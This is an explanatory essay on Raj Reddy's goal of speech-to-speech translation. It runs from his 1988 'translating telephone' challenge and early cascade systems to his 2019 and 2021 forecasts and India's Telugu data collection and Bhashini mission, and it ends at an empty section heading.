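# Raj Reddy on breaking language barriers with AI translation

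## Raj Reddy and the translating telephone of 1988

Raj Reddy is an Indian-born American computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and a pioneer of speech recognition. He shared the 1994 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Edward Feigenbaum. For decades he has argued that computers will let people talk to each other without a common language. In 1988, as president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), he included the "translating telephone", a phone system that would let speakers of two languages converse in real time, in a list of grand challenges for AI. He widened the goal to the top 100 languages in 2019 and to all languages in 2021.

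### From vowels to Sphinx

Reddy grew up speaking Telugu in Katur, a south Indian village of about 500 people with no electricity. In 1963 he began a doctorate at Stanford under John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence". The laboratory had a new computer that could digitise sound, and when McCarthy suggested that a student might use it to build a speech recognizer, Reddy volunteered. As he recalled in John Markoff's *A. M. Turing Award Oral History Interview with Raj Reddy* (2018), he knew of nobody else working on the problem, so he drew on what he had learned at school. Indian scripts follow pronunciation closely, and children learn the vowels first and then the consonants as the vowels modify them, so he started with vowels. Hansen Hsu's *Meet 2021 CHM Fellow Honoree Raj Reddy* (2021), a biography from the Computer History Museum, dates the resulting vowel recognizer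 to 1964. By 1968, two years after his PhD, Reddy had a program that took spoken commands and made a robot arm pick up blocks.

Reddy moved to Carnegie Mellon in 1969. Two years later DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, gave half a dozen laboratories five years to build systems that could recognize connected speech, in which words run into one another, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. Reddy's group built two systems. One of them, Hearsay, was a collection of separate programs, each handling one kind of knowledge (sounds, vocabulary, syntax, the subject under discussion), which posted their guesses on a "blackboard" for the others to use. If the speaker is calling out chess moves, for instance, the position of the pieces rules out most of what he could be saying.

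James and Janet Baker, two graduate students, had built a recognizer called Dragon that used a statistical model of speech and searched every possible word sequence for the best one. Reddy liked the statistical model but thought the search was wasteful. Harpy, which came out of this disagreement, discarded unpromising candidates during the search, so it ran much faster but was no longer guaranteed to find the best answer. By Reddy's account, both Carnegie Mellon systems reached sufficient accuracy while running 100,000 times faster than the slowest of the rival designs.

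Around the same time, Reddy gave five distinguished phoneticians recordings of sentences in Swahili, Marathi and other languages, let them listen as often as they liked, and asked each to write down the sounds. They agreed with one another about 66% of the time. Reddy concluded that even a trained listener writes down what he thinks he heard, which made expert introspection an unreliable basis for programming a machine. The alternative was to let the machine learn from recordings. In the 1980s his student Kai-Fu Lee led Sphinx, a project that extended the Bakers' statistical method until it worked for any speaker. Sphinx was the state of the art in Reddy's laboratory when he gave his address.

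### One sentence through a cascade

A speech recognizer alone produces only a transcript in the speaker's own language. Speech-to-speech translation turns speech in one language into speech in another, and the designers of the 1980s all built it as a cascade of speech recognition, machine translation of the text, and speech synthesis. Akira Kurematsu's *Automatic Telephone Interpretation* (1987), a report from the Japanese laboratory whose work prompted Reddy's challenge, traces one sentence through these three stages.

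A caller in Japan picks up the phone and says "Moshi-moshi, Satoh-san onegai-shimasu." The recognition unit divides the continuous sound signal into individual Japanese words. The translation unit converts those words, now text, into the English "Hello, Mr. Satoh, please." The synthesis unit turns the English text into a voice at the other end of the line. When the listener answers that Mr. Satoh is not at his desk, the system runs the same three steps from English to Japanese.

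This arrangement is weak because each stage relies on the output of the one before it. If the recognizer takes "Satoh" for "Katoh", another common surname, the translation unit will translate the wrong sentence perfectly, the synthesizer will pronounce it clearly, and the listener will have no reason to suspect an error. Kurematsu expected neither recognition nor translation to reach 100% accuracy in the foreseeable future, so he planned for the telephone to ask the speaker to repeat or simplify whatever it could not process, show the translation in writing, and translate its own output back into the speaker's language as a check.

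The usual measure of the first stage is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words in the transcript divided by the number of words spoken.

$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{\text{wrong} + \text{missing} + \text{added}}{\text{words spoken}}$$

If the transcript of the ten-word message "Please tell Mr. Satoh that I will be late today" reads "Please tell Mr. Katoh that I will late today", it has one wrong word and one missing word, so the word error rate is two in ten, or 20%. Added words also count as errors, so a very bad transcript can score above 100%. The measure is crude because it counts every error equally, even though any reader can supply the missing "be", while "Katoh" sends the message to the wrong man.

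### What Reddy asked for in 1988

Reddy's *Foundations and Grand Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (1988), his presidential address, printed in *AI Magazine* that December, lists the translating telephone alongside a world-champion chess machine, a car that avoids accidents and several other goals. He introduced the telephone by pointing to foreign competition, reporting that Japan had begun a seven-year, $120 million project towards a phone system that would let a Japanese speaker converse with, say, an English speaker in real time.

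Ichiya Nakamura (2015), a former official of Japan's Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications, recalled on his blog that the project began while government departments were competing to invent projects with enormous research budgets, after the privatization of the national telephone company had brought in two trillion yen. His ministry was short of people, so his first task in government was to coordinate a master plan for the translating phone, announced in 1985. The laboratory, part of an institute called ATR, opened in April 1986. Kurematsu's report confirms the seven years but not the cost, for which Reddy is the only source here. According to the report, the seven years covered only basic research, and a feasibility study for the ministry had estimated that the whole project would take fifteen.

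Reddy named three problems that had to be solved first, one for each stage of the cascade. Kurematsu's report from the year before shows how far each was from being solved.

The recognizer would have to cope with a large, possibly unlimited vocabulary and with the hesitations, restarts and incomplete sentences of spontaneous speech. Kurematsu thought recognition was the hardest of the three areas. In 1987, a system trained on its user's voice could recognize between 500 and 5,000 words with 98–99% accuracy if the user paused after each word. In natural continuous speech, it could recognize little more than 100 words. Systems that accepted any speaker could recognize a few hundred separately spoken words in the laboratory, with about 95% accuracy. Over the telephone, a recognizer would also have to cope with office noise, circuit noise and a narrow band of frequencies.

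The synthesizer would have to sound natural and preserve the character of the speaker's voice. Machines could already read text aloud in several languages, but Kurematsu found the results neither clear nor natural. He too wanted the output to resemble the original speaker, or at least to offer a choice between a male and a female voice. Tone also mattered, because the wrong stress can change a sentence's meaning.

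Reddy wanted a translation system that could deal with ambiguity, broken grammar and incomplete phrases. The text translators of the time worked only in limited fields, and a person had to tidy the text before translation and correct the result afterwards. Conversation is harder to translate than the documents they handled. Kurematsu's list of the peculiarities of Japanese conversation includes missing subjects, half-missing predicates, heavy use of polite forms and frequent ambiguity. His sample sentence has no stated subject and relies on a polite formula of request. People on the telephone understand such things from the situation, but a 1988 program would have needed somebody to write the situation down for it.

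Sphinx gives a fair idea of how far off a working translating telephone was. Reddy reported that it recognized 94% of words correctly in continuous speech from any speaker, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. This was a remarkable advance compared with Kurematsu's figures, since the Japanese laboratory had chosen about 1,000 continuous words as its starting point and 3,000 as its ultimate research aim. But at 94% accuracy, if errors fell at random, only a little over half of all ten-word sentences would be free of them (0.94^10 ≈ 0.54). Errors tend to cluster in practice, so the real proportion would be somewhat better, but still a poor basis for a phone call in which the next machine in the chain processes whatever it receives as if it were correct. Kurematsu also thought a working telephone might need several tens of thousands of words. Spontaneous speech would lower the accuracy further,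 because people articulate it less clearly and its grammar is less useful for identifying words.

### The dates he gave and the date he did not

In the address, Reddy expected large-vocabulary dictation, in which a person speaks and a machine produces the text, to arrive before 2000. He described unrestricted spontaneous speech as a problem that nobody could solve at the time. In the passage on the translating telephone, which depends on spontaneous speech, he gave no date for it.

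Ganesh Mani's *Artificial Intelligence's Grand Challenges* (2021), a review in the same magazine, rates the telephone as mostly done and describes the challenges as set for the thirty years after 1988. The address gives no such deadline. When Reddy returned to the list in 2019, in the abstract of a lecture called *Grand Challenges in AI*, he described it as a set of "unsolved open" problems and again mentioned no deadline. The thirty-year figure is about how much time had passed when people looked back at the list.

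Reddy's later recollections also suggest that the translating telephone of 1988 was a goal, presented with a list of obstacles, rather than a promise to deliver one by 2018. In 2018 he told Markoff that when he received the Turing Award in 1994, recognizing the spontaneous speech of any speaker was "not even on our horizon". In 2000, he said, he would have answered that it would not happen in his lifetime. People do revise their memories in their own favor, but this one does not make him look like a good forecaster.

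The dictation forecast held up well. In 1997 the Bakers' company, Dragon Systems, released what Hsu calls the first continuous dictation program for personal computers. Recognizers with vocabularies of 50,000 words or more existed by then, according to Alexander Waibel's survey *Multilingual Speech Processing* (1997). But they were designed for users who read aloud or spoke with similar care.

### The first working translators

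Waibel had an interest in the matter, since he had been Reddy's doctoral student and by 1991 had a speech-to-speech translator running with his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon. Waibel's *JANUS* (1991), the paper that introduced the system, reports that it translated continuously spoken English into Japanese and German speech, with an overall performance of 87% on conversations about registering for a conference. A second paper of the same name, by Waibel, Jain and colleagues (1991), reports that the system also took German speech as input, with a translation fidelity of 87% from English and 97% from German.

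Those percentages, which look high beside Sphinx's 94% for recognition alone, were possible because users could say very little. JANUS was one of several systems from a consortium called C-STAR. According to the ITU Association of Japan's *Multilingual Speech Translation* (2018), researchers from several countries began forming C-STAR in 1991 because separate national efforts had reached their limits. The early partners were ATR in Kyoto, Siemens in Munich, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Karlsruhe. Waibel later said their systems had a vocabulary of 500 words, all for conference registration. The systems accepted only grammatical sentences and ran their stages strictly in sequence, so a later stage could not signal to an earlier one that its output made no sense.

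The partners disagreed about how to handle translation, the middle step of the cascade. ATR and Siemens used transfer, which converts the structure of a sentence in one language into a corresponding structure in the other. JANUS used an interlingua, a representation of meaning that is independent of any particular language. It analysed the English sentence into this representation and then generated German or Japanese from it. Adding a language to an interlingua system requires one analyser and one generator, whereas transfer requires a new set of rules for every language pair. However, somebody has to devise a representation that covers everything speakers may mean, which is feasible for conference registration but much less so for general conversation.

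Waibel's group also compared two ways of analysing the sentence. One version of JANUS used a conventional parser with a strict grammar, and the other used a neural network that learned its analysis from examples. The strict grammar helped the recognizer by narrowing down what could come next, while the network was more flexible. This trade-off illustrates Reddy's third requirement, since ordinary speakers violate the same tight expectations that make a small system accurate.

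In January 1993, five years after Reddy's address, the laboratories in Kyoto, Munich and Pittsburgh joined their systems by video link and showed them to the public. Waibel judged that the systems had performed well, given the restrictions. Speakers of different languages could hold a telephone conversation of sorts, but the demonstration met none of Reddy's conditions on vocabulary or spontaneous speech. Companies had built similar demonstrations. AT&T and Spain's Telefónica showed a translator for English and Spanish sentences about currency exchange, with a dictionary of 374 entries, at the 1992 world's fair in Seville.

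The next round of projects tackled spontaneous speech, mostly by limiting what each part of the system had to do. Waibel argued that a translator should work out what the speaker intends and convey that, picking out the important words and asking for clarification where necessary, rather than render every cough and false start. The German government's Verbmobil programme, which began in 1993 with more than thirty partners and was planned to run for eight years, focused on appointment scheduling between people who already spoke some English. Meanwhile the Japanese timetable slipped. Language International's *ATR demonstration* (1993), a trade notice about the three-way link, dated the start of the fifteen-year project to 1984, which implied a finished system around 1999. It reported that a practical system might now have to wait until 2008. In 1997 Waibel knew of no commercial speech translator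 in operation, and he expected unrestricted simultaneous translation to remain impossible for the foreseeable future.

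## Any language to any language: the forecasts of 2019 and 2021

By February 2018 Reddy was no longer pessimistic about spontaneous speech, as he had still been in 2000. He told Markoff that machines could now recognize it, and he credited computing power. Over the next three years he set two goals for translation that went far beyond the telephone of 1988, first for the top 100 languages and then for all languages.

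### The Heidelberg challenges

In *Grand Challenges of AI*, his slides for a talk to young researchers at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum on 27 September, Reddy (2019) sorted his old challenges into finished and unfinished. He counted the chess machine and the accident-avoiding car as done. He put translation on the "unfinished agenda" for the twenty-first century, now as two separate challenges: translating from any of the top 100 languages into any other with less than 5% error, and doing the same from speech to speech. The list also included summaries of books and films, repairs in space and robots that build copies of themselves. In the abstract, he wrote that every item would require "significant breakthroughs".

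In the same slides, he defined a grand challenge as a difficult research effort with "distinct metrics" and argued that a prize and a time limit bring the result sooner. One of his examples was the $25,000 Orteig Prize for a non-stop flight between New York and Paris, offered in 1919 and won by Charles Lindbergh in 1927. The translation challenges had no prize or time limit, and the number they did have is less distinct than it looks.

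Another challenge on the finished list required a program to show that it understood science textbooks by taking an exam. The Allen Institute for AI tested its system on 119 multiple-choice questions from New York's eighth-grade science exams. Methods that looked up matching text got 58.1% right. Adding reasoning methods raised the score to 72.2%, and adding large language models raised it to 90.7%. Anyone can check those percentages against the answer key, but translation has no such key because most sentences have several good translations. Reddy also did not say whether his 5% counted words, sentences or meanings.

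### What 5% error could mean

Suppose a doctor's instruction should be translated into English as "Take two tablets before meals." One system produces "Take two pills before eating" and another produces "Take two tablets after meals." Counting wrong words ranks the second translation higher, because it has one error in five words (20%) and the first has two (40%), even though only the second is dangerous.

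Word error rate works fairly well for speech recognition because the speaker said one particular string of words. A sentence can have several good translations, so the error count in translation depends on which one the judge uses for comparison. It also depends on the language. Telugu, for instance, often uses suffixes where English uses separate words, so one wrong ending can make an error of a word that English would need several words to express.

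Researchers have long used a different score, BLEU, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how closely the words and phrases of a machine translation match those of human translations. In 2021, Analytics India Magazine's *Why Speech-to-Speech Translation Is So Important For Google* reported that, by Google's figures, Translate had gained one BLEU point a year since 2010. But nobody can convert a BLEU score into a 5% error rate, because two competent human translators would also word the same text differently.

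Even if the judges could agree on which words are wrong, the verdict would still depend on whether they scored words or sentences. If a hypothetical system got 97% of words right and its errors fell at random, an average of about 74 out of 100 ten-word sentences would have no wrong word (0.97^10 ≈ 0.74).

| What the 5% counts | Errors of the hypothetical system | Under 5%? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong words | 30 in 1,000 (3%) | Yes |
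| Sentences with any wrong word | about 26 in 100 | No |
| Sentences with the wrong meaning, if one faulty sentence in ten misleads | about 3 in 100 | Yes |
| Sentences with the wrong meaning, if one faulty sentence in three misleads | about 9 in 100 | No |

This system would have to cut its word errors from 3% to about 0.5% to pass the sentence test. The meaning test is the one that matters to users, but somebody who knows both languages has to judge each sentence. Even a sentence with no wrong words can mislead if its tone or level of politeness is off.

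Reddy's habits suggest that he would judge a translation by whether its meaning gets through. In *Oral History of Raj Reddy, Part 2 of 2* (Hsu, 2021), he described dictating a message to his phone. The phone spelled Hsu's first name "Hansan" instead of "Hansen", and Reddy sent the message anyway because Hsu would understand. He also said that an app that translates meetings for participants who speak different languages made "lots of errors" but was good enough for someone who already knew the subject and a little of the language. That standard is generous, because people who know none of the language most need a translator and cannot repair its mistakes in this way.

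### Three stages at 95%

The spoken challenge is harder than the written one if the translator is a cascade, since recognition, translation and synthesis all have to succeed. Suppose each of the three stages handles 95% of sentences correctly, and a failure at one stage has no bearing on failures at the others. The share of sentences that survive all three is

$$0.95 \times 0.95 \times 0.95 \approx 0.857$$

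so about 14% go wrong, nearly three times what Reddy allowed. For 95% of sentences to come through, each stage would need an accuracy of

$$\sqrt[3]{0.95} \approx 0.983$$

which means that it could fail on only about 1.7% of them.

Real systems do not follow this arithmetic closely. Failures tend to coincide, because a mumbled sentence with an unusual name is difficult for both the recognizer and the translator. The overall result is therefore better than the multiplication suggests. A good translation stage can also correct a small error in the transcript, such as a missing article. A figure of 95% also means something different at each stage, since a synthesizer may pronounce a sentence correctly and still sound unpleasant.

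A direct model has no such chain. It translates speech without a separate written transcript, using a single network that has to learn the whole task from recordings. Google introduced one, Translatotron, in 2019, the year of the Heidelberg talk. It avoided passing errors from recognizer to translator, but according to Analytics India Magazine it still performed worse than strong cascades. Google released an improved version in July 2021.

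### From 100 languages to all of them

One hundred languages make 9,900 translation pairs (100 × 99), counting Telugu to Finnish and Finnish to Telugu separately. Reddy did not say how he would rank the top 100 languages. Ranking them by number of native speakers would favour large Indian and Chinese languages, some of which have little translated text, while ranking them by the amount of text online would favour small European languages and make the challenge easier.

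He also did not say whether the error must stay under 5% for every pair or only on average. If four-fifths of the pairs had an error of 2% and the rest had 15%, the average would be 4.6%, but 1,980 pairs would still be far above 5%.

The number of languages soon stopped being the obstacle to translating text. In 2020 Facebook introduced M2M-100, a model that translates between any two of 100 languages without going through English. *Digital Babel Fish*, a 2022 article in Analytics India Magazine, reports that its training covered more than 2,000 directions, about a fifth of the 9,900 possible. For the others, the model had to rely on what it had learned from related pairs. An older design that went through English would have needed only 198 directions, to and from English for each of the other 99 languages, but most translations would have required two steps, and the second could add errors.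 Speech translation lagged behind text; according to the same article, Microsoft's translator supported 105 languages in March 2022 but had only 12 speech translation systems.

On 24 June 2021, at an online event where the Computer History Museum in California honoured him as a Fellow, Reddy predicted that within ten years, by June 2031, a universal translator would let people speak with one another in any language. *Empowering Humanity* (2021), the museum's report of the event, gives the forecast in a single sentence, without an error rate. The forecast adds a deadline and thousands of languages to the one he made at Heidelberg, but omits the earlier measure of accuracy.

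The world has more than 7,000 languages, according to *AI speaks English*, a Massey University news item about research to make AI work for all of them. Seven thousand languages make about 49 million directed pairs, nearly 5,000 times as many as the top 100 make. Nobody would build or test each pair separately, so a universal translator would need some representation that the languages share, as JANUS tried with its interlingua.

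The added languages themselves pose a bigger difficulty than the number of pairs. Many are rarely written, but a cascade needs a transcript. Where speakers have no agreed spelling, engineers lack both the text to train a recognizer and a standard for counting its errors. Most are also low-resource languages, with little recorded speech or translated text to train on. It is also unclear which languages "all" includes, because linguists disagree about where a dialect becomes a language. According to the 2021 article in Analytics India Magazine, the best models still faltered on dialects and informal speech.

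Reddy knew about the shortage of data. Five months after the forecast, he told Hsu that a person can learn something from a single example, while the neural networks of the day needed enormous numbers of them. He did not know how to close that gap but hoped that new methods would. He also complained that dictation software turned Indian and Chinese names into English ones, because it rejected words to which it assigned low probability. Most words in a language with few recordings fall into that category. In February 2022 Meta, formerly Facebook, announced a project to learn languages from only a few examples, but it aimed to cover hundreds of languages, far short of thousands. Manyika (2026), in *AI for everyone in every language*, described Google's version of the larger ambition, which was to go beyond text translation and build models that understand languages as people actually express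 them.

### The wager at the museum

The prediction was part of a game. In the 1990s Reddy and several other computer scientists served on a technology board at Microsoft. After its meetings in Seattle they often went out to dinner, where Reddy made a prediction and the others bet on it. They did this for nearly a decade, for stakes from a restaurant meal to $1,000. The museum brought four of the group back for a live "gameshow" with him.

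John Hennessy, a computer architect and former president of Stanford, agreed with the forecast but had caveats about computing power. A forecast for 2031 assumes there will be enough computing power for thousands of languages, at a price their speakers can afford.

Ed Lazowska of the University of Washington also agreed but had concerns about latency, the delay between the speaker's words and the translation. Faster computers can remove only part of this delay. Japanese puts the verb at the end of the sentence, so a translator into English has to wait for it or guess. Baidu's STACL, a simultaneous translator from 2018, handled this by staying a set distance behind the speaker, as human interpreters do. According to Analytics India Magazine, it started a few seconds into the speech and finished seconds after the speaker had stopped. The less delay listeners will tolerate, the more a translator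 has to guess and the more errors it will probably make, but Reddy's forecast specified neither the latency nor the accuracy.

Gordon Bell, who had designed computers at Digital Equipment Corporation, and Andy van Dam, a pioneer of computer graphics at Brown University, bet against him. The museum's report doesn't give their reasons. Reddy later told Hsu that Bell and Hennessy were "much more pragmatic and realistic of what social systems can do", but he was comparing temperaments, and Hennessy had sided with him on the translator. Viewers could also place bets and see the poll results live, according to the Computer History Museum's page advertising the event, *Empowering Humanity Through Technology*. The audience backed Reddy too, but it had come to celebrate his career, so its support is a weak test of his forecasts.

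The Computer History Museum described the mood as "gentle teasing" among old friends about Reddy's techno-optimism. Analytics India Magazine, a trade publication, made it sound much harsher. It wrote later that year that several critics had "quickly panned" the prediction as "cockeyed techno-optimism", and in 2022 that this optimism had not gone down well with "a section of the community". Neither article names a critic or gives an argument. Since "techno-optimism" is also the museum's word, the critics may only be Bell and van Dam, teasing a friend. The two identifiable doubters were serious judges of computing, and Hennessy's and Lazowska's reservations are more substantive than anything in the magazine.

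Reddy has continued to speak about the future of AI. He was due to join three other former AAAI presidents on a panel at the association's conference in Singapore on 23 January 2026. AAAI (2025) listed new applications, technical challenges, artificial general intelligence and risks among the panel's topics and did not mention translation.

### How his earlier bets turned out

The dinner bets are a small sample, but they are the nearest thing to a track record for this kind of forecast. By the museum's account, Reddy bet in 1993 that AI would have more impact on society than the transistor within ten years. When he talked to Markoff, he remembered the bet as a claim about how things would look in 20 or 30 years. "Everybody laughed," he said. He had surely lost by 2003 under the museum's terms, but his own gave him until 2023 and a much better case. He admitted that the bet was unwinnable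 anyway, because nobody had defined which invention counts as more important. The universal translator is also loosely defined, though less so.

The 1996 bet had better terms. It required a self-driving car to be broadly available by 2006 for less than 20% more than other cars. Reddy lost. In October 2005, five driverless cars finished a desert race organized by DARPA, and Stanford's car won. Hennessy, who had bet against Reddy, told him that he had not expected it to happen so fast. In Heidelberg, Reddy treated that race as settling the challenge of the accident-avoiding car. Yet in November 2021, sixteen years after the race, he remarked to Hsu that nobody could buy a fully autonomous car, and that Tesla came closest. Whether the technology counted as finished therefore depended on whether a demonstration was enough or people had to be able to buy it. In the museum's wording, the translator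 will be "available for people", so a successful demonstration in 2031 should not win the bet.

Reddy told Hsu that most of his bets "ultimately come true", two years late or ten years late. Delays of that length would put the translator between 2033 and 2041. His forecast for the driverless car was already more than ten years late when he said this. A translator is easier to release to the public, since a company can send it to existing phones without the licence that a driverless car needs. But Reddy also said that driverless cars had not been trained on every experience they might meet on the road, and a translator for all languages would similarly have too little training data for languages that hardly anyone has recorded.

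## Speech and translation for India's languages

Reddy's native Telugu is one of India's 22 official languages, which use 12 scripts between them. Mitesh Khapra heads AI4Bharat, a language laboratory at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras. In a September 2024 talk, he said that two Indians picked at random have only a 36% chance of being able to talk to each other, a figure based on the 2011 census and reported in the Kotak IISc AI-ML Centre's *Towards transforming the Indian language technology ecosystem*. Reddy wants translation to help people who share no language, and his plans for India also include people who cannot read in any language.

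### Three barriers in one argument

Reddy was already making this argument in his 1988 address. He held that knowledge is the wealth most worth sharing, but that many of the people who need it cannot read or do not know English. His example was an illiterate farmer in Ethiopia. He concluded that computers must speak and listen in people's own languages.

This conflates three barriers that need different remedies. Suppose the only good leaflet on a crop disease is in English. A farmer who reads Telugu needs only a translation. Her neighbour, who speaks Telugu but cannot read, also needs someone or something to read the translation aloud, and speech recognition if she wants to ask a question. A third farmer has no phone or no signal, so neither translation nor speech technology would help her, even if a universal translator met Reddy's 2021 forecast.

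The figures used in the argument also refer to different barriers. In 2004 Reddy was concerned with 4 billion people who lived on less than $2,000 a year. Carnegie Mellon University describes his research interest as voice computing for 3 billion "semi-literate" people. The Computer History Museum's short profile *Raj Reddy* gives a figure of 2.5 billion illiterate people. These groups overlap heavily, but many poor people can read, and some people who cannot read own a phone.

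Reddy's first attempt to reach people who cannot read relied on a television remote, so speech may not be the only way to reach them.

### From the PCtvt to "Indian language Alexas"

Reddy planned to unveil the PCtvt, a $250 wirelessly networked computer, at the end of 2004. According to the Taipei Times (2004), it would also work as a television, telephone and videophone, and people could operate it with a simple remote control instead of a keyboard. Rediff, an Indian news site, reported a target price of under 10,000 rupees in India and listed Microsoft, Intel, the University of California, Berkeley and two Indian institutes among his partners. The plan also included speech recognition, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Dr Raj Reddy makes PCs talk the masses language* (2004), which summarized an Indian newspaper report.

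The device was designed to be inexpensive and to use video and a remote control so that people who could not read could operate it. It did much less to address language barriers, since two people on a videophone still need a common language.

In *Speech Interfaces for Equitable Access to Information Technology*, Plauché and Nallasamy (2007) found few success stories for speech technology in developing regions. People had often proposed speech as the key to universal access because talking comes naturally, requires no literacy and works over existing telephone networks. Plauché and Nallasamy attributed the lack of success to low literacy, variation between dialects and the prohibitive expense of creating the language resources that a speech recognizer needs.

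When Reddy spoke in Heidelberg on 20 September 2016 about voice computing for three billion people, millions already had speech recognition in their homes or on their phones. Amazon sold the Echo, a loudspeaker whose assistant, Alexa, answers spoken requests, and Apple's phones had Siri. Reddy complained that companies built these products for "commercially-viable languages" such as English and Mandarin, according to the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's blog post *Could Amazon Echo improve life in a rural Indian village?*. People who can already read a global language have the least need to talk to a computer. Speakers of isiXhosa or Uyghur might gain far more from it, and the forum's *Three big ideas to change the world with Raj Reddy* adds people whose languages have no written form.

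He thought companies could serve these people at a profit. Almost a billion people lived on less than $2 a day, and he argued that together they could spend billions of dollars daily on food, medicine and household goods. That estimate is a little too high, because a billion people with less than $2 each spend less than $2 billion. The market also looks less attractive when divided by language. If a million of these people speak a particular language, they spend under $2 million a day in total, and the company that supplies the voice assistant would keep only a small fraction of that.

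Reddy also said in Heidelberg that "the technology exists" and that adapting Siri to new languages would not take very long. Four years later, on 5 October 2020, he was more specific about what this required in a keynote at an Indian government summit on AI. According to IndiaAI's summary, *We should develop Indian language Alexas and task-specific spoken language apps*, he said that speech-to-speech translation could overcome India's language divide, but that each language would need 100,000 hours of speech and 100 million words of text. Listening to that much speech would take 34 years at eight hours a day.

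With such data, people who cannot read would be able to shop, bank, pay bills and watch videos by talking. Reddy wanted industry to build "Indian language Alexas" as well as apps for single tasks, which are easier to build because a bill-paying app, for example, only has to handle a limited range of requests. He listed two prerequisites, a connected population trained in digital literacy and fibre connections of unlimited capacity.

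In 2024 Reddy's emphasis moved towards teaching people to read. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Pioneer With Provocative Plans for Humanity* mentions his talk in Hong Kong that year on eliminating the literacy divide with AI. Kalinić's *Smartwatches for pandemic control and AI at the service of humanity* quotes him, on his return to Heidelberg, as saying that AI should aim at "making illiterate people literate". He also expected that people would eventually be able to watch any film, read any textbook and talk to anyone, whatever the language. Deccan Herald's *AI can improve literacy, but poses dangers like Deepfake* (2024) reports that he said in a Bengaluru lecture that December that AI could raise literacy rates and give individuals personal teaching. The Hindu's *AI's benefits to humanity are enormous* adds that he spoke of bridging the language divide.

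A voice assistant lets a villager pay a bill without reading. A tutor that teaches her to read takes longer to help, but afterwards she can read a contract or a medicine label even when her phone battery is dead.

### Two thousand hours of Telugu

Reddy chaired the governing council of the International Institute of Information Technology (IIIT) in Hyderabad, which set out to collect some of the missing data. Its speech laboratory had worked on recognition for ten years and had 50 to 60 hours of recordings. IIIT Hyderabad's *IIITH Kicks Off Largest Crowdsourcing Speech Project To Connect Voice with Vernacular* describes a plan to gather about 2,000 hours of spoken Telugu in a year, as a pilot for other Indian languages, and credits Reddy with inspiring it.

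The team planned to collect speech from volunteers through debates and "Just-A-Minute" speaking contests at colleges, which would produce more natural speech than reading from a script. It also hoped to recruit the people who write Telugu Wikipedia. Splitting the recordings into pieces and transcribing them was harder than recording, and Anil Kumar Vuppala, one of the project's leaders, called it "a very laborious process".

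The institute reached its target. IIIT Hyderabad's *ASR Challenge*, the page for a contest to build the best Telugu speech recognizer, announces the release of 2,000.8 hours of read, conversational and spontaneous speech in regional varieties of Telugu, some of it against moderate background noise. This was about 35 to 40 times what the laboratory had before, and 2% of the 100,000 hours Reddy had asked for. The chip company NVIDIA came first for accuracy in both tracks of the contest, according to its *Speech AI Expands Global Reach With Telugu Language Breakthrough*, so developers could at least start work without waiting for the full amount.

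The crowdsourced transcripts vary in accuracy. This complicates the word error rate, which is calculated as if the human transcript were correct. If a volunteer mishears a word that the recognizer gets right, the recognizer's word is scored as an error, while a mistake they both make is not counted.

Khapra's talk gives an idea of the price. He considered a collection of a million sentences in each of the 22 official languages, at 15 words per sentence and 3 rupees per word:

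$$22 \times 1{,}000{,}000 \times 15 \times 3 = 990 \text{ million rupees}$$

This was about $12 million at the time. At 120 words a minute, 15 million words take a little under 2,100 hours to say, so the money would buy roughly one Telugu-sized collection per language. Reddy's 100,000 hours would cost about 48 times as much at the same rate, or more than $550 million for all 22 languages, which a large technology company could afford but would want a reason to spend.

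Developers usually save money by training on a large amount of messy web material and adding a small amount of carefully prepared data. This works well for English, but there is much less web material in Indian languages. Rajeev Sangal, a computational linguist and the founding director of IIIT Hyderabad, puts their combined share of internet content at less than 0.1%.

### Bhashini and Sangal's claim

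Sangal also conceived Bhashini, the Indian government's language translation mission. In September 2018 the chairman of the prime minister's science advisory council asked him whether technology could translate scientific material from English. Sangal proposed speech-to-speech translation among all 22 official languages and English, which makes 506 translation directions (23 × 22). In an interview, *A Revolution In Indian Languages Is Waiting To Be Unleashed* (Kanavi, 2025), he said that companies left to follow the market had ignored almost a third of these languages.

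Bhashini is a cascade with extra components that remove hesitations and identify names. Sangal chose university lectures as the main target because conversation is harder to translate. He also expected errors, so he wanted people to be able to correct the output of every stage, which an editor can do for a recorded lecture but not for a live call.

By October 2025 the mission had produced more than 350 models in over 20 languages. Sangal reported that it had helped translate more than 200 university courses from English into about eight Indian languages. He also said that many ministries used its voice assistants to answer questions about government schemes and help people fill in forms, but he gave no number of users. He said that commercial services and public participation were "much delayed" compared with the technology.

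A phone service from IIIT Hyderabad can use such a cascade to serve people who cannot read. Lakshmi calls and asks, in Telugu, "Kanti ante yenti?" The system records her question, turns it into Telugu text and translates that into English as "What is light?" A Hyderabad start-up supplies the document-processing software, and IIT Madras the synthetic voice. Lakshmi needs neither English nor a screen. The service also lowers the third barrier because she makes an ordinary phone call, though she still needs a phone.

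However, she cannot easily spot a mistake. The written check in Kurematsu's plan would not help her, and she cannot look over a transcript as Reddy did with "Hansan". The service could repeat her question aloud before answering, but this would slow the call. People who cannot read therefore need a more accurate recognizer than people who can, but they are likely to get a worse one because companies have put most of their effort into the languages of richer customers.

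Sangal, speaking as the founding chair of the mission's executive committee, claimed in the interview that Bhashini's technology was "as good as or better than" that of the multinational companies, but he offered no error rate or side-by-side test. He also said that the companies had a hundred times as much Indian-language data, but that it was of poor quality. Better data can make up for some of that difference, but measuring how much would require a test.

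The claim is most believable where the companies offer little, or where Bhashini specialises. Sangal argued that systems perform very differently in real situations than on standard benchmarks, and that Indian start-ups could win in particular fields such as health or farming. A system trained on the vocabulary of government schemes might well do better than a general one on calls about pensions, but worse on casual conversation. That would be useful, but a narrower achievement than the one claimed.

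The choice of test sentences matters too. Khapra complained that earlier benchmarks for Indian languages consisted of sentences translated from English. A system could do well on those and still struggle with what people naturally say in Hindi or Telugu. His laboratory made a benchmark of sentences that originated in Hindi. A fair trial of Sangal's claim would run the same recordings of Indian callers through Bhashini and its rivals, and have bilingual judges compare the translations.

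### More languages, open to anyone

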